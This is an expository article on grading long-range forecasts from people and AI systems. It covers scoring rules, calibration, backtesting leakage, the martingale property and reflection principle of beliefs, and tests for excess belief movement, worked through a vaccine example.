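# Supervising long-range forecasts with early resolutions and consistent belief updates

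## Grading forecasts whose outcomes lie years away

A long-range forecast is a probability for an event whose outcome will stay unknown for years, such as whether a vaccine against a given disease will be in general use ten years from now. People who plan around such events want to know which forecasters to trust, and developers who train AI systems to forecast need a measure of error that training can reduce. On short-range questions, both groups wait for the outcome and compare it with the probability. Waiting ten years is impractical, so researchers have looked for earlier evidence of a forecast's quality.

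Grading works the same way for people and machines, and it is simplest for yes-or-no questions. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question, dated 12 December 2023, about whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from orbit by June 2024. The forecaster may use only what was known on the question date. The answer, yes, arrived on 14 March 2024. This is the question's resolution, after which anyone can score the forecasts. For a long-range question, the answer that arrives years later is the final outcome, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no.

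### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between them, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A forecast of 0.30 scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 0.50 always scores 0.25, which is a convenient baseline for ignorance. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.30 scores 1.20 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. The two rules differ most at the extremes. The Brier score can never exceed 1, while the logarithmic score is infinite if an event occurs that the forecaster gave a probability of zero. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) report in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*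 that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and that Metaculus, a similar site, uses the logarithmic score.

Brier proposed the quadratic rule in 1950 to stop forecasters from improving their scores by misreporting what they believe. To see how it does so, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. The score the forecaster should expect is

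q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when p = q. A forecaster who believes 0.30 therefore expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.30, and 0.25 from reporting either 0.10 or 0.50. A scoring rule is proper if an honest report gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its expected value has slope −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) completes the proof by showing that the curve bends the same way throughout.

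Other plausible rules fail to make an honest report the forecaster's only best choice. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed 0.30 would expect a penalty of 0.3 + 0.4p for reporting p, and would do best to report zero. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster favoured the right side, has a milder flaw. It gives reports of 0.51 and 0.99 the same score, because it doesn't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of one half. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that accuracy is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

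A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters care about their expected score. In a contest that rewards only first place, a bold guess can be the better strategy. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) quote the winner of a 2022 contest who deliberately adjusted their answers to raise their chance of winning. They also warn against comparing average Brier scores across different sets of questions, since a low average may reflect easy questions. A forecaster who knows only the base rate b, meaning how often such events happen, has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for a 5% event.

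### Calibration and information sets

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the events they gave a 30% chance happen. Calibration is a sensible requirement but a weak one. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. A forecaster who has noticed the pattern and says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days is calibrated, but so is one who says 50% every day. The first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25.

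The gap arises because the average Brier score, with days grouped by their forecast, is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is the average squared distance between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days that received it. The refinement score is the average variance of the weather within each group. A forecaster who knows about the weather puts similar days together, which lowers the refinement score. Calibration requires no such knowledge, because Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can follow a procedure that guarantees it in the long run whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is the better test of expertise.

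A less useful forecast can even be better calibrated. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals enter a conclave and one becomes pope. A forecast that gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecast gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the future pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. It is miscalibrated, since one in five of the front-runners succeeds, but it has a better (lower) average Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

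The two rain forecasters differ in their information sets, meaning everything each one knows at a given date. The best possible forecast is the probability of the event given that set, so two people can both be right while stating different numbers. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that a forecast is calibrated if and only if it equals the expected outcome given some information set. That set may be nearly empty, as it is for the forecaster who says 50% every day. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that more information never worsens the expected score of a forecaster who uses it correctly, and that under a strictly proper scoring rule it improves the expected score unless it leaves the forecast unchanged.

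The vaccine can serve as a worked example, with invented numbers. The long-range question is whether the vaccine will be in general use in ten years. An early question is one that resolves sooner and whose answer bears on the final outcome. Here, the early question is whether a clinical trial now under way, which will report within one year, will succeed. The probability of success, event S, is 0.4. If the trial succeeds, the vaccine has a 0.6 chance of being in general use in ten years. If it fails, the chance is 0.1, since a rival vaccine might still arrive. The last two numbers are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities of the final outcome given an answer to the early question.

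| Result of the trial after one year | Probability today | Probability of a final yes, given that result |
|---|---|---|
| S (success) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| not S (failure) | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Today's correct forecast is the average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance that each will apply: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. Its expected Brier score is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. Once the trial has reported, the correct forecast will be either 0.6, with an expected score of 0.24, or 0.1, with an expected score of 0.09. The average of these two scores, weighted by the chance of each trial result, is 0.15. Knowing the trial result therefore lowers the expected Brier score by 0.06, and today's forecaster is no less competent for not knowing it.

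### What a ten-year delay does to the grade

Suppose a second forecaster looks at the same evidence and says 0.60 today, twice the correct figure. If the vaccine is in general use ten years later, the second forecaster scores 0.16 and the correct forecaster scores 0.49. This will happen three times in ten, so even after the full wait, a single outcome may rank the two forecasters in the wrong order.

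It takes many questions to distinguish a correct forecaster from a wrong one. If the correct forecast is q and the wrong one differs from it by d, the wrong forecaster's score is worse by an average of d² per question, and this difference has a standard deviation of 2d√(q(1 − q)). The expected difference in average score therefore reaches twice its standard error after about 16q(1 − q)/d² independent questions. When the correct forecast is 0.30, this is about 37 questions for a wrong forecast of 0.60 and more than 1,300 for one of 0.35.

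FutureSearch, a group that builds and tests AI forecasting agents, gives counts of resolved forecasting questions in its report *The best forecasters agree with themselves*. The Good Judgment Project, the best-known human tournament, had about 500 in four years. The professional Superforecasters, people with exceptional records who work for the company Good Judgment, had 554 in eight years, and Metaculus had about 12,000 in a decade. Most of those questions ran for far less than ten years.

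A large number of questions is not always enough either. FutureSearch compared nine AI agents on the same 1,430 resolved questions and could separate only 22 of the 36 pairs. The four agents just behind the leader had Brier scores within 0.004 of one another. Questions about the same period are also far from independent. Paleka and colleagues point out that a presidential election or a pandemic can affect the outcomes of a large share of them at once, so a thousand questions may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones would. A developer who posed a thousand ten-year questions today would wait a decade for a single set of correlated outcomes, and newer models would long since have replaced the one being graded.

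### Why replaying the past does not help

Testers can grade forecasts on short questions without waiting by using questions that have already resolved. They restrict the AI system to information from before the question date, then score its answers. Paleka and colleagues call this backtesting, and FutureSearch calls it pastcasting. FutureSearch's current question set, BTF-3, has 1,900 questions from May and June 2026, which the agents research in a frozen copy of the web. A full run takes hours to grade. The method works only if the events are more recent than the model's training data.

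A ten-year question cannot meet that condition. Its outcome is available now only if the forecast date is ten years in the past, and as FutureSearch observes, every current model has already learned about those ten years in training. The model can answer from that knowledge, and a good score would then measure recall. Cutting off its web access doesn't remove what it has already learned. A developer could train a separate model only on text from before the forecast date, but its score would not measure how well the model in use forecasts.

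Even over shorter spans, information about the future leaks in by several routes. Paleka and colleagues found that search engines restricted to old pages still reveal later knowledge. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned results about American electoral politics, which the phrase came to be associated with because of the events of January 2021. Stated training cutoffs are also unreliable. One version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that their governments announced the following month, although the model may have guessed.

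The selection of questions can also reveal their answers. One set of test questions that had resolved by January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" A question of that form can resolve twelve years early only if the answer is yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early in this way. The problem is worse for long-range questions, because the ones that have already resolved are mostly those where the event happened early.

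### Signals that arrive before the outcome

On short-term questions, AI forecasters are now close to the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935) and down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. Such results give people a reason to ask the same systems ten-year questions, for which no comparable record exists. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that Metaculus's contests between people and bots use only short-term questions, which limits what they can show.

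Three kinds of evidence are available before the final outcome. First, an early question, such as the vaccine trial, resolves within a year. We can then score the forecaster's probability of S directly and see which of its conditional forecasts applies. Second, a sequence of forecasts on the same question can be checked for predictable drift. If a forecaster uses information correctly, its beliefs form a martingale, meaning that today's forecast equals the expected value of next year's. Third, a later or better-informed forecast, called a reference forecast, can stand in for the missing outcome. For example, next year's forecast of 0.6 or 0.1 can be used to score today's 0.30 or as a training target for it.

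## The martingale property of beliefs

Checking a series of forecasts for predictable drift relies on a theorem of probability. A martingale is a sequence of quantities in which the expected value of the next one, given everything known so far, equals the present one. The standard example is a gambler's wealth during a run of fair bets. Beliefs have the martingale property if they form such a sequence.

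### Definition and proof

Let Y be the final outcome (1 or 0), Iₜ the forecaster's information set at date t, and pₜ the probability of a final yes given that information. The expected value of a quantity that is either 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1, so pₜ = E[Y | Iₜ]. The property follows in one line:

E[pₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = E[ E[Y | Iₜ₊₁] | Iₜ ] = E[Y | Iₜ] = pₜ.

The middle step is the law of iterated expectations. If someone averages a better-informed estimate over everything they might learn, they get back their current estimate. With only a few possible findings, the proof is simple addition. In the vaccine example, the probability of a successful trial and a final yes is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the probability of a final yes without a successful trial is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. These add up to today's estimate of 0.30.

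A belief with this property may still be more likely to fall than to rise. The correct vaccine forecast will fall by 0.20 with probability 0.6 and rise by 0.30 with probability 0.4, so its expected change is zero. Applying the property to each year in turn shows that today's forecast also equals the expected forecast at any later date.

The proof assumes that the forecaster revises beliefs by moving to the conditional probabilities they already hold, which philosophers call conditionalization. It also assumes that the forecaster loses no information, so that Iₜ₊₁ contains everything in Iₜ. Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, points out that the forecaster must also be able to describe the possible findings in advance. This is restrictive over ten years, because some of the evidence will concern things nobody has yet thought of.

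A converse also holds. *Superconditioning* (2024) proves that a move from one belief to a set of possible later beliefs can be represented as conditionalization if and only if the earlier and later beliefs satisfy a general form of the reflection principle, discussed below.

The expected change in belief must be zero given what the forecaster knows today, not only on average across outcomes. Suppose a forecaster learns the trial result, moves to 0.6 or 0.1, and then forgets the result and returns to 0.30. The average change from forgetting, over successes and failures, is 0.4 × (−0.30) + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0. The property still fails, because anyone who sees a forecast of 0.6 can predict that it will fall.

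### Own probabilities and real frequencies

The expected value in the definition depends on which probabilities go into it. If they are the forecaster's own, the property requires only coherence, meaning that the forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. A tester can check this today by asking the forecaster how likely each trial result is and what the forecast would be after each. If they are the real frequencies with which evidence arrives, the forecaster must also be right about what evidence to expect, which a tester can check only by watching how forecasts change over many questions.

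The forecaster from the previous section who gives the vaccine a probability of 0.60 can satisfy the first version and fail the second. On the correct figures, the trial succeeds in 80% of the cases that end with the vaccine in general use (0.24/0.30) and in about 23% of the cases that do not (0.16/0.70). Suppose this forecaster accepts both percentages and is wrong only in starting from 0.60.

| | Correct forecaster | Wrong forecaster |
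|---|---|---|
| Forecast today | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Probability given to trial success | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Forecast after success | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Forecast after failure | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Expected forecast next year, by own probabilities | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Expected forecast next year, by real frequencies | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The wrong forecaster expects no change on average, but the trial succeeds only 40% of the time, so the average forecast falls by about 0.10, a third of the way to the correct figure. Some errors cause no such drift. Another forecaster might correctly give the trial a 40% chance of success, but move to 0.9 if it succeeded and 0.4 if it failed. That forecaster would also say 0.60 today, and the forecast would not change on average when the results came in.

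Each of these two forecasters expects the other's forecast to drift. By the wrong forecaster's probabilities, the correct forecast of 0.30 should rise to 0.39 on average. In general, two people who start with the same belief should expect new evidence to leave each other's belief unchanged on average. If they start with different beliefs, each should expect the other's to move towards their own, and to move further if the evidence is more accurate. *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026) takes this result from earlier theoretical work and tests it in an experiment.

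Participants in the experiment predicted another person's beliefs about factual statements, some of them politically charged. They knew the other person's starting belief and how accurate the evidence that person would see was. Participants who shared the starting belief expected it not to change on average, however accurate the evidence. Those who disagreed expected the other person to move toward their own view, but they predicted hardly any more movement when the evidence was more accurate. The experiment supports the martingale property as a description of how people think about others' beliefs, but it does not show whether people's own forecasts drift.

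### Questions with a deadline

Many long-range questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date, and the correct forecast for these questions usually falls as time passes. For example, if an event has a 5% chance of happening in each of the next ten years, provided it has not already happened, the chance that it happens by the deadline is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.401. After one year without the event, nine years remain and the chance is 1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.370.

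The forecaster can therefore predict today, with 95% confidence, that next year's forecast will be lower. The forecast still has no expected drift, because the likely fall of 0.03 is balanced by a 5% chance that the event happens and the forecast rises by 0.60 to 1. Allowing for rounding, next year's expected forecast is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.370 = 0.401, the same as today's.

The same holds in every later year. As long as the event has not happened, the forecast is 0.226 after five years, 0.05 at the start of the tenth, and zero at the end. For about 60% of such questions, the forecast falls every year until it reaches zero, and this does not violate the martingale property.

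A tester who looked only at questions still open would be misled. Of 1,000 independent questions like this one, about 774 would still be open after five years, and the forecast on each would have dropped from 0.401 to 0.226. The other 226 would have resolved yes, so the average over all 1,000 would still be 0.401.

Sorting questions by their final outcome has a similar effect. Among the cases in which the vaccine comes into general use, the correct forecast rises from 0.30 to an average of 0.50 when the trial reports. Among the rest, it falls to an average of 0.21. Agranov and Detkova attribute the general result to Francetich and Kreps (2014), who showed that if an event is going to happen, a person's expected later belief in it is higher than their present one. The forecaster has not made an error, because nobody knows the outcome in advance.

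A steady forecast on the same question would violate the property. If a forecaster believed in the 5% yearly chance but planned to stay at 0.401 after an uneventful year, their expected forecast a year from now would be 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.401 = 0.431, which is higher than today's. How fast a forecast should fall depends on when the event could occur. If the event could only happen through a vote in the tenth year, nine years without it would be no reason to change the forecast.

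### The reflection principle

The proof shows that anyone who updates in a certain way has the martingale property. Philosophers have asked whether every rational person must have it. Bas van Fraassen argued that they must in "Belief and the Will" (1984), which introduced the reflection principle. Let P₀ be a person's probabilities now and P₁ their probabilities at some later time. For any event A,

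P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

Conditional on later giving A probability r, you should give it probability r now. This means treating your future self as an expert. Averaging over the possible values of r shows that your probability today equals the expected value of your later probability.

Huttegger distinguishes three principles called reflection. The weakest requires only that today's belief lie within the range of beliefs one might later hold, so a forecaster who will say either 0.6 or 0.1 next year cannot say 0.7 today. A stronger one requires today's belief to equal the expected later belief. Van Fraassen's conditional form is stronger still, and Huttegger identifies this one with the martingale property.

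A forecaster who overreacts illustrates the difference between the last two forms. Suppose this forecaster will say 0.75 if the trial succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average is still 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.30, so the expected later belief equals today's. But the real chance after a success is 0.6, so the conditional form fails. The error becomes visible one step later, when forecasts of 0.75 fall on average.

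### The arguments for it

The best-known argument for reflection is about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money, and a diachronic Dutch book is one whose bets are made at different times. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) lays out the argument in three premises. The first is that someone who gives an event probability p regards p dollars as a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. The second is that a person who violates reflection will accept, at their own fair prices, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The third is that anyone whose beliefs make such bets look fair is incoherent.

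The second premise needs a demonstration, and a forecaster who expects to lose a debate can provide one. This forecaster gives the vaccine a probability of 0.30 and is about to hear a debate on it. They think there is an even chance that an eloquent speaker will talk them up to 0.70, and that otherwise they will stay at 0.30. They regard eloquence as no evidence about vaccines. On the supposition that the speaker persuades them, their probability today is therefore still 0.30, where reflection requires 0.70. A bettor who knows all this proposes three bets:

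1. Today, the bettor buys a ticket from the forecaster for 30 cents. It pays one dollar if the vaccine comes into general use. If the debate does not persuade the forecaster, the bet is off and the bettor gets the 30 cents back.
2. Also today, they make a side bet at even odds. The bettor pays the forecaster 20 cents if the debate is persuasive and collects 20 cents if it is not.
3. After the debate, if it was persuasive, the bettor sells the forecaster an identical ticket for 70 cents.

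Each price is fair by the forecaster's beliefs at the time. If the debate is persuasive, the two tickets cancel out at a loss of 40 cents, and the forecaster gains 20 cents on the side bet. If it is not, the forecaster's only loss is 20 cents on the side bet. Either way, the forecaster is 20 cents poorer years before anyone knows whether the vaccine is in use.

Michael Goldstein derived the martingale property for expected values in "The Prevision of a Prevision" (1983), where "prevision" means expected value. Huttegger describes this as a more general coherence argument than van Fraassen's. Goldstein's later version, in *Temporal coherence*, starts from a principle about preferences. If you know for certain that you will not prefer penalty B to penalty A at some later time, you should not prefer B to A now.

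The martingale property follows from this. Let Z be any unknown quantity and F your future expectation of it. Compare a penalty of (Z − F)² with a penalty of (Z − F − c)², where c is any fixed nonzero number. Once you know F, you will expect the second penalty to be larger by c², so you will prefer the first. By the principle, you should not prefer the second now. Today you expect the second penalty minus the first to be c² − 2c·E[Z − F], which is negative for some c unless E[Z − F] = 0. So your present expectation of Z must equal your present expectation of F.

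Huttegger offers a further argument, based on accuracy rather than bets. For a natural class of scoring rules related to the proper ones, the plan for future beliefs with the best expected score is to adopt one's conditional expectations. Under today's correct probabilities, the overreacting forecaster's plan to say 0.75 or 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.165, which is worse than the 0.15 for a plan to say 0.6 or 0.1.

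### Foreseen mistakes

The main objections, which Briggs collects, describe people who have good reason to distrust their later beliefs. In an example from David Christensen (1991), a drug called LSQ makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take it, reflection requires you to be 99% sure now. William Talbott (1991) imagines someone eating spaghetti who knows that they will later forget this meal and remember only that they have spaghetti for dinner 10% of the time. Reflection would require them to assign a probability of 0.10 to the claim that they are eating spaghetti.

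Several replies accept these cases and limit the principle. Briggs proves a qualified version, which applies if you are certain that you will update by conditionalization and that whatever you learn will be true. The proof groups the possible findings by the belief they would lead to. The event has probability r conditional on each finding that would lead to a belief of r, so it also has probability r conditional on that group as a whole. The drug and forgotten-dinner cases violate the conditions, so the qualified principle does not apply to them.

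The conditions are strict, and a forecaster may well update correctly for ten years while doubting that they will. For people with such doubts Briggs derives a second formula, called Distorted Reflection:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ.

Here Dᵣ is the amount by which you expect r to exceed what your evidence will support. Briggs applies this to an example from Patrick Maher (1992) about a magician, Persi. You are 90% sure that Persi knows how a coin landed, and you know that he will convince you completely of whatever he reports. If he is only guessing, he is right half the time. A report of heads therefore supports a belief of 0.95, but you will hold a belief of 1, so Dᵣ is 0.05. Supposing that Persi will convince you the coin landed heads, your present probability for heads should be 0.95.

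Someone who expects good evidence to lower their confidence should lower it now, rather than distrust the expected change. Luc Bovens (1995) describes a scientist at a small-town university who believes they have made a major discovery but knows that most scientists in their position justifiably come to doubt theirs within three months. Bovens meant the example to show that the scientist may stay confident until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs thinks the scientist should already be less confident if they expect that evidence to be true and not misleading.

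The betting argument still needs an answer after these replies, since the forecaster at the debate does lose 20 cents. Christensen answers that one person's beliefs at different times need not agree, any more than two people's beliefs must. Hedden defends a general view of this kind in *Time-Slice Rationality*, on which a person's earlier and later selves are related much as two different people are. He accepts that this view conflicts with both reflection and conditionalization. Briggs objects that inference and planning would be impossible without some agreement between a person's earlier and later beliefs.

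Briggs rejects the third premise instead. A sure loss may show incoherence, or only self-doubt, the suspicion that one will be incoherent. To tell them apart, Briggs holds the bets fixed and asks how they would turn out in every possible situation, including those in which the person had believed something else. Suppose the debate fails to persuade the forecaster, so they make only the first two bets. Had it persuaded them, and had the vaccine then failed to come into use, those two bets would have earned them 50 cents. Since they could have made money on those bets, the loss shows self-doubt. Someone who violates conditionalization would lose money on the corresponding bets in every situation, which Briggs counts as incoherence.

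*Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that this test is too strict a standard for coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes that a person is incoherent only if they would accept bets that lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. Under this proposal, the betting argument for the ordinary laws of probability succeeds, the one for reflection fails, and the one for conditionalization remains an open question.

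Other critics object to the betting setup. The third bet takes place only if the forecaster has reached 0.70, so the bettor needs to know the forecaster's probability. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that van Fraassen's argument works only if this knowledge is infallible. If the bettor can be wrong, a person who violates reflection but updates by conditionalization faces no sure loss, whereas a person who uses any other updating rule still does. Isaac Levi and Maher had objected earlier that a sensible person would see the loss coming and refuse the first bets. Skyrms (1993) replied with a stricter definition of a sure loss that accounts for the order of the bets, and showed that the argument for conditionalization still works under that definition.

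Defenders of the principle have also moved away from betting arguments. Van Fraassen (1995) uses none in answering cases like that of Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would impair his judgement. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, keeps reflection for learning and other favourable changes, and adds a separate backward-looking principle for forgetting. Goldstein makes the most modest claim, that the preference principle is "not a rationality requirement". Doctor Jekyll may reasonably expect to judge worse as Mister Hyde. Troffaes and Goldstein note that people may also reconsider evidence they already have, and that the mathematics of probability does not require their later beliefs to match their earlier conditional ones.

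The critics have shown that a rational person can expect their own beliefs to drift, but none of them disputes the theorem. It still holds for anyone who is certain that they will learn only truths and update on them correctly.

### Expecting to be persuaded

Suppose first that the forecaster trusts the debate and expects the speaker to win only by presenting good evidence. Then a forecast of 0.30 is inconsistent with an even chance of moving to 0.70, because the expected later forecast would be at least 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35. The chance of reaching 0.70 can be at most 0.30/0.70, or about 43%. If it is 25%, the forecaster must drop to about 0.17 when the speaker fails to persuade them, since a lack of good evidence in a fair debate counts against the vaccine.

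If the forecaster attributes the whole effect to eloquence, Distorted Reflection applies with D = 0.40, and 0.30 is the right forecast today. Their expected forecast after the debate is 0.50, so the sequence drifts, and only the later belief is at fault. A tester who saw many such forecasters rise from 0.30 to an average of 0.50 could tell from the drift that something was wrong, but not which forecast to correct. If 30% of the final outcomes were yes, raising the first forecast to 0.50 to remove the drift would worsen its average Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25.

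## Statistical tests of belief updates

If a forecaster uses information correctly, nothing known today predicts how the next revision will turn out on average. A tester with a record of many past forecasts can check this without knowing any final outcomes. For any function f of the forecasts up to date t, the martingale property implies that

E[f(p₀, …, pₜ) · (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)] = 0.

Each choice of f gives a different test. A constant f tests whether forecasts rise or fall on average. Setting f to the previous revision tests whether revisions tend to continue or reverse. No data set is large enough to try every f, so a tester has to pick one that can detect the errors forecasters are likely to make.

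### Regressions on earlier revisions

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available at the time. A tester can rarely list all that information, so Nordhaus tested a weaker condition, in which the information set consists only of past forecasts. Revisions should then have no correlation with earlier revisions. In the regression

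pₜ₊₁ − pₜ = a + b(pₜ − pₜ₋₁) + error,

both a and b should be zero.

In the vaccine example, the overreacting forecaster from the previous section moves from 0.30 to 0.75 if the trial succeeds and to 0 if it fails. Suppose this forecaster corrects the forecast to 0.60 or 0.10 a year later. After a success, a rise of 0.45 is followed by a fall of 0.15. After a failure, a fall of 0.30 is followed by a rise of 0.10, so the slope b is −1/3 in both cases. A slow forecaster might instead absorb the result over two years, moving from 0.30 to 0.45 to 0.60 after a success and from 0.30 to 0.20 to 0.10 after a failure. Each revision repeats the one before, a pattern economists call momentum, so b is 1.

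A tester can also regress revisions on the belief pₜ. A negative slope means that high forecasts tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, as they would if they were too extreme. The simplest test is enough to detect the error of the forecaster who wrongly starts from 0.60, because that forecaster's probability falls on average when the trial's results are reported.

Nordhaus applied the regression to forecasts of macroeconomic figures, energy consumption and oil prices. These are quantities rather than probabilities, but the same logic applies. Of 51 tests, 50 showed a positive correlation between revisions. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had earlier examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 and concluded that forecasters absorb news slowly. The pattern was also consistent with forecasters being reluctant to make large, sudden changes.

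Momentum is harder to interpret in a group's average forecast. If half the group learns the trial result this year and the other half next year, the average will move in two steps even though every member updates correctly.

### Movement and uncertainty reduction

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) bases a test on two quantities. Belief movement is the sum of squared changes in a probability over time. Uncertainty reduction is the fall in p(1 − p) between the first belief and the last. If a forecaster's beliefs form a martingale, the two are equal in expectation, so a forecaster who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

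To derive the equality, let p be today's belief and p′ the next one. Subtracting the uncertainty reduction from the movement gives

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The forecaster knows 2p − 1 today, and the expected value of p − p′ is zero, so the right-hand side is zero on average. Adding up the steps extends the result to any period.

For the correct vaccine forecast, expected movement in the first year is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.06. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.21 to an average of 0.15. Uncertainty reaches zero when the question resolves, so expected movement over the whole ten years is 0.21. This holds whether the news arrives in one announcement or in hundreds of small steps.

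Movement must be the sum of squared changes. If it were the sum of absolute changes, a correct forecaster could accumulate any amount of it by making many tiny updates up and down.

Researchers usually report the ratio of average movement to average uncertainty reduction. A ratio of 1.2 means that beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty can account for. The ratio doesn't depend on how often people report their beliefs, so researchers can compare data sets with different reporting intervals. The slope of Nordhaus's regression does depend on reporting frequency, because a reversal that takes a month will not show up in yearly forecasts.

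### Excess movement and excess certainty

The right-hand side of the derivation also shows which errors the test can detect. It is positive on average when forecasts drift towards 0.5, and negative when they drift away from it. To connect this with known biases, Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 draft of the paper uses a model based on odds, p/(1 − p). A correct forecaster multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the news is if the final outcome is yes than if it is no. In the model, a biased forecaster raises one of these two factors to a power:

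new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β.

A forecaster with α below 1 gives too little weight to their prior beliefs, which is called base-rate neglect, while one with α above 1 gives them too much, which is a form of confirmation bias. A forecaster overreacts to news if β is above 1 and underreacts if it is below 1.

The table applies the model to the vaccine example, using powers of one half and two. The last row shows the forecaster who starts from 0.60 but updates correctly. The trial's true chance of success is 40% in every row.

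| Forecaster | After success | After failure | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 1.00 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = ½) | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 1.51 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.089 | 0.48 |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.161 | 0.140 | 1.15 |
| Underreaction (β = ½) | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.75 |
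| Wrong starting belief | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.084 | 0.065 | 1.29 |

The ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction does not show whether a forecaster is too certain or too uncertain. Uncertainty should fall by 0.060 in the trial, but it falls by 0.140 with overreaction and 0.089 with confirmation bias, so both errors make the forecaster too certain. The ratio is above 1 for overreaction, because movement rises even more than certainty does, but below 1 for confirmation bias. It is also below 1 for underreaction, which leaves the forecaster too uncertain. To tell these errors apart, a tester needs to know the correct movement and the correct reduction in uncertainty, and cannot get either from the forecasts alone.

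The test also can't detect errors in updates that start from 0.5, where 2p − 1 is zero. If a forecaster always moved from 0.5 to 0.75, the updates would violate the martingale property, but the ratio would be exactly 1. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. In betting data, Augenblick and Rabin found overreaction early in events and underreaction later, which nearly balanced over the whole event.

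The overreacting forecaster, who says 0.75 or 0, passes the test in the first year because movement and uncertainty reduction are both 0.135. After the forecast returns to 0.6 or 0.1, total movement is 0.15, but uncertainty has fallen by only 0.06. For the slow forecaster, who takes two years to absorb the result, total movement is 0.03 and uncertainty again falls by 0.06.

Augenblick and Rabin compared the tests on simulated forecasters who each received a long run of noisy signals. With 100 series of beliefs, the movement test detected mild overreaction in 62% of samples, and the best regression on past revisions detected it in 14%. For slight base-rate neglect, the figures were 70% and 24%. Both tests did poorly when forecasters started with a belief of 0.6 instead of the correct 0.5. The movement test detected this error in 6% of samples, barely more than the 5% expected by chance, while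 a simple test of the average revision detected it in 52%. They warn that the ranking depends on the type of error. If forecasters overreact and then correct themselves in the next period, a regression on the last revision is probably the better choice.

### Results from people and markets

The largest set of individual forecasts in the 2019 draft comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2014. It contains 593,218 probabilities from 3,408 volunteers on 291 events. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part but not for accuracy. Few forecasters recorded a final belief of 0 or 1, so Augenblick and Rabin added each event's outcome as the last belief. Movement was then 1.20 times uncertainty reduction, and 64% of the forecasters had excess movement. Without the added outcomes, the ratio was 1.32.

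Excess movement also appears to be a stable trait. Forecasters' excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.23 with their excess movement in the second half, and at 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average. A tester could therefore identify unusually volatile forecasters before any long-range question resolves.

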